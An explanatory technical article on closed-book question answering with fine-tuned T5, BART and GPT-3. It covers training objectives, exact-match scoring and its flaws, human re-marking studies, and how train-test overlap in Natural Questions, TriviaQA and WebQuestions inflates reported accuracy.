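# Closed-book question answering with fine-tuned language models, and why accuracy on hard factual questions stays low

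## What closed-book question answering is and how a model is fine-tuned for it

In closed-book question answering, a language model has to answer a factual question, such as "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", without consulting any documents. It can use only what is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, by training it further on pairs of questions and answers, and found that it could compete with systems that search Wikipedia. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, showed that the usual test sets overlap considerably with their training sets, and that models do far worse on the questions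 that don't overlap.

Closed-book question answering differs from two related tasks in that the model has no text to consult. In reading comprehension, the model gets the question together with a passage that contains the answer, such as a paragraph from an encyclopedia, and has to pick the answer out or restate it. In open-book question answering, the system must find the relevant text itself in a collection of documents, often all of Wikipedia. Roberts and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students may look things up. In a closed-book exam, students must have memorised everything they need beforehand.

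The comparison is a good one, except that a student revises from a syllabus, while the model does most of its learning on general text that doesn't mark which facts the exam will cover. Roberts and colleagues concede that their training objective doesn't guarantee that the model will learn any particular fact. They also note that the model saves computation and memory because it doesn't search a large collection or process long documents. But it doesn't indicate where an answer came from, and it produces realistic-looking wrong answers when it is unsure.

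### Parameters, tokens, encoder and decoder

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns text into probabilities for further text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function. Training repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the probabilities fit the training text better. T5, released with *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), comes in five sizes, from about 60 million parameters to about 11 billion. Whatever the model has stored about El Alamein is spread across its parameters, with no entry that an engineer could look up or correct.

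The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. T5's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare surname may take several.

T5 is an encoder-decoder transformer, a neural network built around self-attention. Self-attention replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the others, so each token's representation depends on its context. The encoder processes the whole input at once. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's result and the tokens it has already written to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

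The decoder matters in closed-book question answering because it can write any string as an answer. BERT, the best-known model of the period, has only an encoder. It handles reading comprehension by marking which tokens of the passage form the answer, so it cannot answer this way without a passage. For this reason, *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li et al., 2022) used BART, the other encoder-decoder model common in this research, for its closed-book tests.

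### Pre-training T5 and BART

Both models are trained in two stages. Pre-training uses large amounts of unlabelled text and a task made from the text itself, such as filling in missing words. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller labelled set. Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) explains that this combination often works far better than training on the labelled data alone.

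For T5, Raffel and colleagues collected about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web text, which they called C4. The exercise deletes 15% of the tokens at random, in short runs that average three tokens in the final models, and puts a distinct marker in place of each run. Their own example starts from this sentence:

> Thank you for inviting me to your party last week.

After masking, the encoder receives:

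> Thank you (gap A) me to your party (gap B) week.

The decoder must then write only the missing words, "for inviting" for gap A and "last" for gap B. The final T5 models were trained this way on about a trillion tokens of text.

Filling such gaps mostly trains the model in grammar and idiom, and only occasionally in facts. Roberts and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about the birth of Franklin D. Roosevelt in January 1882. The masking removes part of the name and the word "in" but leaves the date visible, so on that pass the model practices completing the president's name but not producing the date. Salient span masking, an extra round of pre-training that always removes a name or a date, is meant to correct this.

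The original T5 checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) had also been trained on labelled tasks, including reading comprehension, but not on any dataset that Roberts and colleagues later used for closed-book questions. For a cleaner test, they also ran T5.1.1, a second family of models pre-trained only on unlabelled text.

In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) at Facebook trained a model of the same name to reconstruct whole documents from corrupted versions. For the full-scale model, they masked 30% of the tokens, replacing each chosen run with a single mask symbol, and shuffled the order of the sentences. Given the party invitation with its two gaps, BART would have to write out the complete sentence, including the words that were never missing. It would also have to predict how many tokens belong in each gap, since a mask may stand for several tokens or none. This large BART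 has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and was trained on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages.

### Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs

QA fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues training on pairs of a question *q* and an answer *a*, with no supporting passage. The question goes into the encoder, for T5 with a short prefix that identifies the task. The target for the decoder is the literal text of the answer, a sequence of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, here of length *T*. The training program measures how badly the model predicts that text with a quantity called the loss:

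$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, q)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and the term after the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the question and the correct tokens before it. During training the decoder always continues from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen differently, which is called teacher forcing. *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same expression for a transformer that rewords questions. This loss is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Making it small is the same as making the correct answer likely, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains for supervised fine-tuning in general.

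Suppose the correct answer is "Jack Higgins", the author of *The Eagle Has Landed*, and "Jack" and "Higgins" are one token each. If the model gives "Jack" a probability of 0.5 and, after "Jack", gives "Higgins" 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.4 and the loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.92. An optimiser works out how each parameter affects the loss and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the two probabilities later reach 0.9 and 0.95, the loss drops to about 0.16.

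Roberts and colleagues took their settings from the original T5 work without tuning them further. They used a constant learning rate of 0.001, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights, and batches of 196,608 tokens. For the original T5 checkpoints, they set dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting, to 10%. For the smallest dataset, they halved the batch size and doubled the dropout. They held back 10% of the training pairs, trained on the rest for 20,000 steps, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the held-back pairs. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel similarly chose their fine-tuned BART checkpoint by its score on a development set.

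Most of those 20,000 steps were unnecessary. Accuracy on the held-back pairs typically levelled off after a few hundred steps and did not fall afterwards. Three hundred batches contain about 59 million tokens, compared with the trillion used in pre-training. For many questions, fine-tuning may well only teach the model to respond with a short answer, using facts it had already learned. But accuracy would level off in the same way if the model had quickly learned which answers are common in the training set, and the same answers were common in the held-back pairs because they came from the same pool.

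At test time the model answers by greedy decoding, which means it takes the most probable token at each step, however low that probability is, until the answer is complete. Every training question is paired with an answer, so fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to decline.

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer string. A model can give "Egypt" a high probability because it learned to associate El Alamein with Egypt in pre-training, or because fine-tuning included a similar question with the answer "Egypt". The loss is equally low in both cases, so fine-tuning does not push the model to recall facts from pre-training when it can answer from a question's resemblance to a training question. Whether a test score reflects recall or resemblance depends on the questions in the test.

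### The three datasets

Most closed-book studies of this period use the same three collections.

| Dataset | Example question | Reference answer | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open version) | What does the zip in zip code stand for? | Zone Improvement Plan | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? | Egypt | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 |
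| WebQuestions | What airport is closer to downtown Houston? | William P. Hobby Airport | 3,778 | none of its own | 2,032 |

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built the dataset *Natural Questions* from real Google searches. They took queries of eight words or more that several users had typed within a short period, and kept those for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. Annotators then looked for the answer on that page, and found a short answer, or a plain yes or no, in 36% of cases. The dataset was meant for reading comprehension. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) created the open version in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They kept only the questions with short answers, and discarded the Wikipedia pages and any answers of more than five tokens.

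So every answer in the open version appeared on a Wikipedia page. Roberts and colleagues found that additional pre-training on Wikipedia made virtually no difference to T5's scores, and they suggest that C4 already contained many of the articles. If they are right, many of the facts that T5 gets wrong were in its training text.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The quiz enthusiasts who wrote the questions already knew the answers, and Lee and colleagues point out that such questions often contain hints that a genuine search query would lack. WebQuestions is much smaller, and its questions come from Google's search suggestions. Crowdworkers matched them to entries in Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and things. WebQuestions has no development set, so researchers hold out some of the training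 pairs. Lee and colleagues held out 361.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel report that the standard splits of all three datasets are random, and that no dataset contains the same question twice in the same words. A random split is good practice because it keeps the training and test questions alike in subject and style, but it can put one wording of a question in the training set and another in the test set. Different wordings of a question arise because many people search for the same things and quiz writers return to the same facts.

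### Exact match

The usual score is exact match (EM). It comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, and gives the percentage of a model's answers that are identical to one of the reference answers once both have gone through some light cleaning. For closed-book questions, Roberts and colleagues put both strings into lower case and strip out articles, punctuation and duplicate spaces. With *N* test questions, *â* for the model's answer, *R* for the set of reference answers and *n* for the cleaning step:

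$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, n(\hat{a}_i) \in \{\, n(r) : r \in R_i \,\} \right]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the cleaned answer is among the cleaned references and 0 if it is not.

One Natural Questions item that Roberts and colleagues checked by hand is "what does the ghost of christmas present sprinkle from his torch", with the reference answers "little warmth" and "warmth". If a model answered "A little warmth.", cleaning would remove the capital, the article and the full stop, and the remaining "little warmth" would score 1. T5 answered "confetti", which matches neither reference and scores 0. "Warmth and light" would also have scored 0, because the metric gives no partial credit.

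The metric is stricter when a question has fewer reference answers. TriviaQA accepts any Wikipedia alias of the right answer, and Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel count an average of 13.7 references per question in it, against 2.4 in WebQuestions and 1.2 in Natural Questions. The metric is occasionally lenient, as in the open version of Natural Questions, where "Ringo Starr" alone counts as a fully correct answer to a question about who the members of the Beatles are.

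## Benchmark scores, and how many of the wrong marks were deserved

By exact match, the best fine-tuned T5 of 2020 answered about a third of Natural Questions correctly, rather more of WebQuestions, and about 60% of TriviaQA's official test. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 in four sizes, and the scores in the final version of their paper rise with every step in size:

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, official test |
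|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with SSM | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| T5.1.1-XXL with SSM | about 11 billion | 35.2 | 42.8 | 61.6 |

SSM is salient span masking, and T5.1.1-XXL is the largest of the T5.1.1 models.

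Increasing the model's size fiftyfold, from Base to 11B, adds 21 points on TriviaQA, 9.3 on WebQuestions and only 6.7 on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions gain is about 1.2 points per doubling, and if that trend continued, a model would need well over a hundred trillion parameters to score 50 on that benchmark. SSM adds 10.4 points on TriviaQA with no increase in size, which is about the gain that the TriviaQA trend would give for a model seven times as large.

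Roberts and colleagues also tried a harder form of Natural Questions, in which the model must list every answer that an annotator gave. T5-11B did this for 34.6% of the questions, and for 36.2% with SSM. The best reading-comprehension system, which was given the right Wikipedia article, scored 51.9%.

### Why the same model appears with different scores

Many later papers report scores of 36.6 on Natural Questions and 44.7 on WebQuestions for T5-11B with SSM, where the table above has 34.8 and 40.8. The higher scores come from the first version of the paper by Roberts and colleagues, for which they trained on the training and development pairs together and tested the last checkpoint. For the final version, they held back a tenth of the training pairs to choose the checkpoint, which left fewer for training. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel tested the older model and note that it was trained on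 about 10% more data than the other models in their comparison.

Every model in the table scored lower in the final version. On Natural Questions, the drop ranges from 1.1 points for T5-Base to 2.7 for T5.1.1-XXL with SSM. This is a little surprising if fine-tuning only teaches the model to give short answers, because a tenth more examples should hardly matter to a model that already has tens of thousands. The extra pairs may have helped by supplying answers that also appear in the test. But Roberts and colleagues also chose the checkpoint differently in the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra pairs.

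The model labels also get mixed up. *PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a collection of 65 million machine-written question-answer pairs, lists a score of 35.2 for "T5-11B-SSM". The final paper by Roberts and colleagues lists that score for T5.1.1-XXL.

TriviaQA causes more serious confusion because researchers use two different sets of test questions. For the official test set, they submit answers to a server, which marks them. Most open-book studies instead use the "open split", which takes the 11,313 official development questions as the test set and part of the training data as a new development set. The official test is about ten points easier. RAG, an open-book system described below, scores 56.8 on the open split and 68.0 on the official test. *PAQ* gives the best T5 model 51.8 on the open split, against 61.6 on the official test.

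The first version of the T5 paper made this mistake. It listed T5's 60.5 on the official test in the same column as the best open-book system's 57.9 on the open split, and concluded that T5 had the best result yet on TriviaQA. On the same questions, the open-book system scores about six points higher than the best T5 model. The final version of the paper puts the two sets in separate columns.

### BART and the open-book systems

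Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel compared BART-large, which has roughly 400 million parameters, with three open-book systems. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, fetches the passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's, and marks the answer in one of them. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages in a similar way but has BART write the answer. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) passes 100 passages at once to T5-Large, which then writes the answer. All the TriviaQA scores here are for the open split:

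| System | Searches Wikipedia | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, open split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | no | 26.5 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| T5.1.1-XXL with SSM | no | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.8 |
| DPR | yes | 41.3 | 42.4 | 57.9 |
| RAG | yes | 44.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 |
| FiD | yes | 51.4 | not tested | 67.6 |

T5 compares well with slightly older systems, such as the 2019 retrieval system by Lee, Chang and Toutanova, which scored 33.3 on Natural Questions and 36.4 on WebQuestions. But open-book systems improved quickly, and by summer 2020 FiD led the best T5 by 16 points on Natural Questions.

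The most useful comparisons are between systems built on the same model. BART scores 26.5 on Natural Questions without documents, and 44.5 as the part of RAG that writes the answers. T5-Large scores 28.5 alone and 51.4 inside FiD. So these models can interpret many questions and phrase the answers acceptably when given the relevant text. In the closed-book setting, they lack the fact itself or a way to access it.

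### GPT-3 without fine-tuning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the same three tests to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning it. The prompt contained either the question alone (zero-shot) or the question preceded by one solved example (one-shot) or several dozen (few-shot).

| Dataset | Zero-shot GPT-3 | One-shot GPT-3 | Few-shot GPT-3 | T5-11B with SSM, first version |
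|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beats T5 even with no examples in its prompt. Its few-shot score comes from the official test server, so it is comparable with T5's 60.5. T5 with SSM scores higher on the other two datasets, although GPT-3 is sixteen times larger. Without SSM, T5-11B scores lower than few-shot GPT-3 on WebQuestions.

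Brown and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions requires very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia, and that the style of the WebQuestions answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3. The large gains from a few examples fit the point about style, since sixty-four examples can show a model how long an answer should be but can't teach it many facts. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3's pre-training text already contained most of the TriviaQA test questions and answers. This is plausible because the questions come from public quiz websites, and it would make the score of 71.2 less impressive.

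*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports scores for a family of models that answer from examples in the prompt. With 64 examples, the Natural Questions score is 3.4 for a model with 417 million parameters, 16.5 at 7.1 billion, and 28.2 for Gopher, the largest, at 280 billion. Fine-tuned T5-Base scores 25.9 with 220 million. The models differ in design and pre-training text, but T5-Base is unlikely to have stored more facts from pre-training than a model thirty times its size. Its fine-tuning on 79,000 question-answer pairs must account for much of the difference, either by teaching the expected form of answer or by supplying the answers themselves.

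The form of an answer affects its score. Even with examples in the prompt, Gopher tended to add extra information, and its developers found many correct answers that the metric didn't count. This raises the question of how many of T5's answers were correct but marked wrong.

### The 150 answers that Roberts and colleagues read

Roberts and colleagues took 150 answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong, and read them. They sorted them into four groups:

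| What they found | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | 62.0% | 93 |
| The answer was right but phrased differently from the reference | 13.3% | 20 |
| The answer was right but missing from the references | 13.3% | 20 |
| Nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source article | 11.3% | 17 |

When asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, T5 answered "confetti", which is one of the 93 answers that were actually wrong. A typical example of the 17 unanswerable questions is about who currently holds an office, since the right answer depends on when the question was asked.

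From these shares Roberts and colleagues estimated a fairer score of 57.8. The calculation gives the model credit for the 40 answers that were right and removes the 17 unanswerable questions from the test. For a starting score *s*, in percent:

$$\text{corrected score} = 100 \times \frac{s + \frac{40}{150}(100 - s)}{100 - \frac{17}{150}(100 - s)}$$

If the starting score *s* is 36.6, exact match marked 63.4% of the answers wrong. Of these, 16.9 points deserve credit, raising the score to 53.5. Removing the unanswerable questions, another 7.2 points, leaves 92.8% of the test, and 53.5 out of 92.8 is 57.6%. The final paper's best score, 35.2, gives only 56.6. Getting exactly 57.8 requires a starting score of 36.8, and the closest published score is 36.6. So the correction probably applies to the older model, whose training included the development pairs.

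Most of the increase, from 36.6 to 53.5, comes from giving credit for right answers that had been marked wrong. But the sample is small. Of the 150 wrong marks sampled, 40 were for right answers, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 34%, which would put the score between 49 and 58 before any questions are removed.

There are also two reasons to think the method favours the model. Roberts and colleagues removed unanswerable questions only where T5 had failed, so any others where T5 matched the reference answer by luck still counted as correct. They also read only the answers marked wrong, so answers that matched a mistaken reference answer still counted as correct too. For example, one reference answer in Natural Questions gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

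### Re-marking by other researchers

Three later studies had people mark answers to the same kinds of question, though none of them re-marked a fine-tuned closed-book model.

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest for question-answering systems that fit within limited disk space. The organisers wrote a new test set in the style of Natural Questions and offered T5 as a baseline. With SSM, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 28% by exact match, and the 60-million version scored 17.6%. The leading entries all used retrieval, and human raters assessed only their answers.

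Three raters judged each answer, searching the web if needed. They labelled it definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect, and the majority decided. Facebook's entry, the best in the contest by this measure, scored 53.9% by exact match, 67.4% when raters' definitely correct answers were counted, and 79.9% when possibly correct ones were included. The organisers also examined 50 questions where exact match had rejected a definitely correct answer. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference, as with "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE". In 20%, the question could refer to more than one person or event, and in 14%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, such as a month where the reference gave a year.

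The raters often disagreed about what counted as correct. For "who has the most superbowl rings", two of the three raters marked the player Tom Brady as definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. All three gave different verdicts on the Pittsburgh Steelers, which is the right answer if the question is about teams. Any human-marked score depends partly on how generous the raters are with questions like this.

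In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) took 301 random questions from the open version of Natural Questions and collected answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers marked every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. Ten of the systems used retrieval. The other two were closed-book and used the same model with different prompts. This was InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When InstructGPT was given only the question, its accuracy was 12.6% under automatic marking and 71.4% under human marking. With 64 examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 75.8% when people did the marking, which moved it from second-last place to first. It led the best retrieval systems by 2.7 points, which is too small a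 gap to mean much with 301 questions.

Much of that large correction comes from the length of the answers. InstructGPT tended to write whole sentences, and exact match counts "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" as wrong when the reference is "1995". Fine-tuned T5 gives short answers in the style of the references, so it rarely loses marks this way, and we can't assume that its score would double too. But the result casts doubt on the earlier comparison between T5 and GPT-3 on Natural Questions, because GPT-3's seven-point deficit could easily come from the form of its answers.

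Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, marked far more answers. They used 1,938 questions from TriviaQA and the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions, minus 590 whose answers change over time or whose references were plainly defective. Instead of exact match, they scored the language models with a looser test that accepts any answer containing a reference answer. Human marking still raised the score of GPT-3.5, answering from its parameters alone, from 50.7 to 65.5 on Natural Questions and from 71.0 to 78.4 on TriviaQA.

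Gains in points are hard to compare across these studies because a system with more answers marked wrong can gain more. The last column below divides each gain by the share of answers that string matching marked wrong. Every row uses Natural Questions or the contest's new questions in the same style, and T5's figure includes the unanswerable questions.

| Markers | System | String matching | People | Wrong marks reversed |
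|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | T5-11B with SSM | 36.6 | 53.5 | 27% |
| Min and colleagues | UCLNLP-FB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 9% |
| Min and colleagues | NAVER RDR | 32.1 | 42.2 | 15% |
| Min and colleagues | Facebook's best entry | 53.9 | 67.4 | 29% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 24% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | EMDR², a retrieval system | 53.2 | 73.1 | 43% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 | 63% |
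| Wang and colleagues | FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 30% |

T5's 27% is unremarkable among systems that give short answers, but high for a system that scores so low. The two contest entries that scored about as well as T5 had only 9% and 15% of their wrong marks overturned. Weak systems give more answers that really are wrong, so a smaller share of their wrong marks should be undeserved. Either T5 is unusual because it writes freely instead of copying from a page, as Roberts and colleagues believe, or they marked more leniently than the contest's raters. The older T5 model would score 46 if 15% of its wrong marks were undeserved, and about 64 if 43% were.

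The true accuracy of the best fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions was probably about one half, well above the published third, so the objection to exact match is sound. But human marking does little to close the gap to the open-book systems, because it raises their scores too, and most of the answers marked wrong that Roberts and colleagues examined were in fact wrong.

### Models as markers

Human marking is slow, so both 2023 studies also tested whether a language model could do it. The model is given the question, the reference answers and the system's answer, and labels the system's answer correct or incorrect.

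GPT-3.5 was good at judging short answers. Wang and colleagues found that it agreed with the human verdict on 93.6% of FiD's answers, compared with 96.3% for a second person and 89.7% for exact match. It did much worse on the long answers of Bing Chat, a chatbot that searches the web, where agreement fell to 69.5%. Checking whether the answer contained the reference answer did better, at 82.3%.

Kamalloo and colleagues found that some such errors come from answers with unsupported claims. Human markers rejected 86 of the 301 answers that InstructGPT gave without examples (zero-shot), and 47 of those 86 contained claims that the markers could not trace to any source. When InstructGPT marked the answers itself, it accepted 30 of these 47. It therefore scored its zero-shot version above its few-shot version, 77.1 to 67.8, while people ranked them the other way round. GPT-4 made the same mistake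 only 9 times. The models used as markers in these studies are old by the standards of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well a current model would mark. T5's answers would be among the easier ones for a model to mark because they are short.

### New questions and repeated questions

None of these studies sorted the undeserved wrong marks by whether a reworded version of the test question appeared in the training set. That breakdown matters more than the corrected total for deciding whether a model recalls facts from pre-training. If a rise from 37 to 54 came mostly from new questions, T5 recalled considerably more from pre-training than its score suggested, but the rise could also have come mostly from questions whose answers it had been trained on during fine-tuning.

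If the same share of wrong marks were undeserved on new and repeated questions, correcting them would narrow the gap between the two scores but not close it. Suppose that share is 27%. A score of 70 would then rise to 78 and a score of 10 would rise to 34, so the gap would shrink from 60 points to 44. At that rate, 73% of the gap remains whatever the two scores are. The gap would close completely only if a much larger share of the wrong marks were undeserved on new questions than on repeated ones.

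There is some reason to expect exact-match scoring to be somewhat harsher on new questions than on repeated ones. When a model has trained on a question, it can repeat the training answer, which an annotator worded under the same instructions as the test reference. On a new question it has to produce its own wording. One contest entry that fits this idea is UCLNLP-FB, which finds the most similar question in a stored collection that includes the Natural Questions pairs, and returns the answer stored with it. Hand marking overturned only 9% of its wrong marks, against 15% for NAVER RDR, which copies its answers out of Wikipedia passages and had almost the same exact-match score. But the two systems are quite different, and neither is closed-book. Settling the matter for T5 would require marking its answers by hand, separately for new and repeated questions.

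## Test sets divided by what the training set already contained

About 30% of the questions in each of the three standard test sets are rewordings of a question in the training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel identified these repeats by hand and scored models separately on repeated and new questions. On Natural Questions, T5-11B with SSM correctly answered 77% of the repeated questions, but only 9% of the questions whose answers never occur in the training set.

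### Counting the overlap

Lewis and colleagues measured overlap in both answers and questions. To find answer overlap, a program cleaned the reference answers the same way exact-match scoring does, then looked for each test answer among the training answers. A test question with the answer "Zeus" has answer overlap if any training question has the same answer, even if the two questions ask about different things.

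Question overlap is stricter, because the training set must contain a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. Software that looks for paraphrases misses some and wrongly flags other questions, so the researchers checked a random 1,000 questions from each test set by hand. For each one, a program listed the training questions whose answer was the same as the test answer, contained it, or was contained in it. If there were more than 50, it kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. Three annotators then marked the paraphrases in these lists. A test question with an empty list counted as new.

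Two annotators judged the same 100 examples and agreed on 93% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. A kappa of 0.85 is good for a judgement as loose as whether two questions mean the same thing.

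| Share of test questions with | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question overlap | 27.5% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Answer overlap | 57.9% | 63.6% | 71.7% |

The question-overlap figures have a sampling error of about three points either way. TriviaQA has the most answer overlap partly because it accepts many aliases for each answer, so each test question has more chances to match a training answer.

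A typical duplicate in Natural Questions is the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie". The training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie", with the same answer, Jason Marsden. Lewis and colleagues examined 100 such pairs and found that 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more understanding. In one of the harder pairs, from TriviaQA, the test question is about the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived. The training question is about where Aidan founded a monastery, with the added clue that a 1970s folk-rock band had the same name as the island. A repeated test question in Natural Questions has an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training set, so the model usually gets several chances to learn the answer.

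The count probably misses some repeats, since the annotators saw only training questions with similar answers. But a few of the published examples are hardly paraphrases. One WebQuestions test question asks where bin Laden was found and killed, and the training question listed as its duplicate asks in which country. Both have "Abbottabad" as the reference answer, so a model that had memorised the training pair would still be marked correct.

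### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues divided the test questions into three groups. "Question overlap" contains questions repeated from the training set, which a model can answer by recalling the matching training pair. "Answer overlap only" contains new questions whose answers also appear in the training set, so a model could answer them by choosing among the answers it saw there. "No overlap" contains questions whose answers never appear as training answers, so the model has to produce an answer that fine-tuning never trained it to produce.

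The exact-match scores on Natural Questions were:

| System | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with SSM | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART-large | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |

T5 does better on repeated questions than any of the systems that can search Wikipedia, but it falls far behind all of them on new questions. BART answers less than 1% of the no-overlap questions correctly.

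The WebQuestions results are kinder to T5:

| System | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with SSM | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| BART-large | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| RAG | 45.5 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 21.1 |
| DPR | 42.4 | 74.1 | 39.8 | 22.2 |

T5 has no TriviaQA scores because Roberts and colleagues divided that dataset differently. BART scored 67.3 on TriviaQA questions repeated from the training set, 16.3 on those where only the answer appeared in it, and again 0.8 on those with no overlap.

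The T5 model here is the older one, which also trained on the development questions. Lewis and colleagues compared the test questions only with the training set, so a few of the "new" questions may not have been new to T5.

### A baseline that copies training answers

To test how far memorising alone could get, Lewis and colleagues built a system that finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. It can't give an answer that is missing from the training set. One version measures similarity by counting shared words, giving rare words more weight (TF-IDF). The other, the "dense" version, compares the lists of numbers that DPR's question encoder produces for the two questions.

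| Dataset | Copying, TF-IDF | Copying, dense | BART-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.2 | 26.7 | 26.5 |
| TriviaQA | 23.5 | 28.9 | 26.7 |
| WebQuestions | 19.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

The dense version does about as well as BART overall. It leads by about seven questions out of 3,610 on Natural Questions but trails on WebQuestions. The similarity is striking because BART was pre-trained on 160 gigabytes of text, while the copying system has only the training pairs.

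The two systems have similar overall scores, but the copying system is better on repeated questions, by 14 points on TriviaQA. BART therefore doesn't reliably reproduce even the answers it was trained on. It is a little better than the copying system on new questions with familiar answers, scoring 10.2 against 7.0 on Natural Questions. The copying system necessarily scores zero on no-overlap questions.

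Lewis and colleagues conclude that BART is incapable of producing an answer that it didn't see in training. That is nearly right. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* breaks down BART's answers to 2,026 WebQuestions items:

| BART's answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs among the training answers | 604 | 1,189 |
| Does not occur among them | 5 | 228 |

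BART writes a new answer about one time in nine, but only 2% of these are correct, compared with 34% of the answers it repeats from training. Even the five correct ones combine words from training answers and the question. BART also relies too heavily on familiar answers, which make up 88.5% of what it writes, although only 59.3% of the reference answers occur in the training set. The same study found that BART scored 1.5% on questions adapted from SQuAD, of which only about 1% are repeats.

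Training on more question-answer pairs can raise BART's score on the no-overlap questions. For *PAQ*, Lewis and colleagues trained BART on the 65 million machine-written pairs together with Natural Questions, and its score on these questions rose from 0.8 to 9.4, while its score on repeated questions fell from 67.6 to 52.8. However, "no overlap" refers only to the Natural Questions training set. About 90% of the answers in the Natural Questions validation set occur somewhere in the 65 million pairs, so many of the questions were no longer really new to BART.

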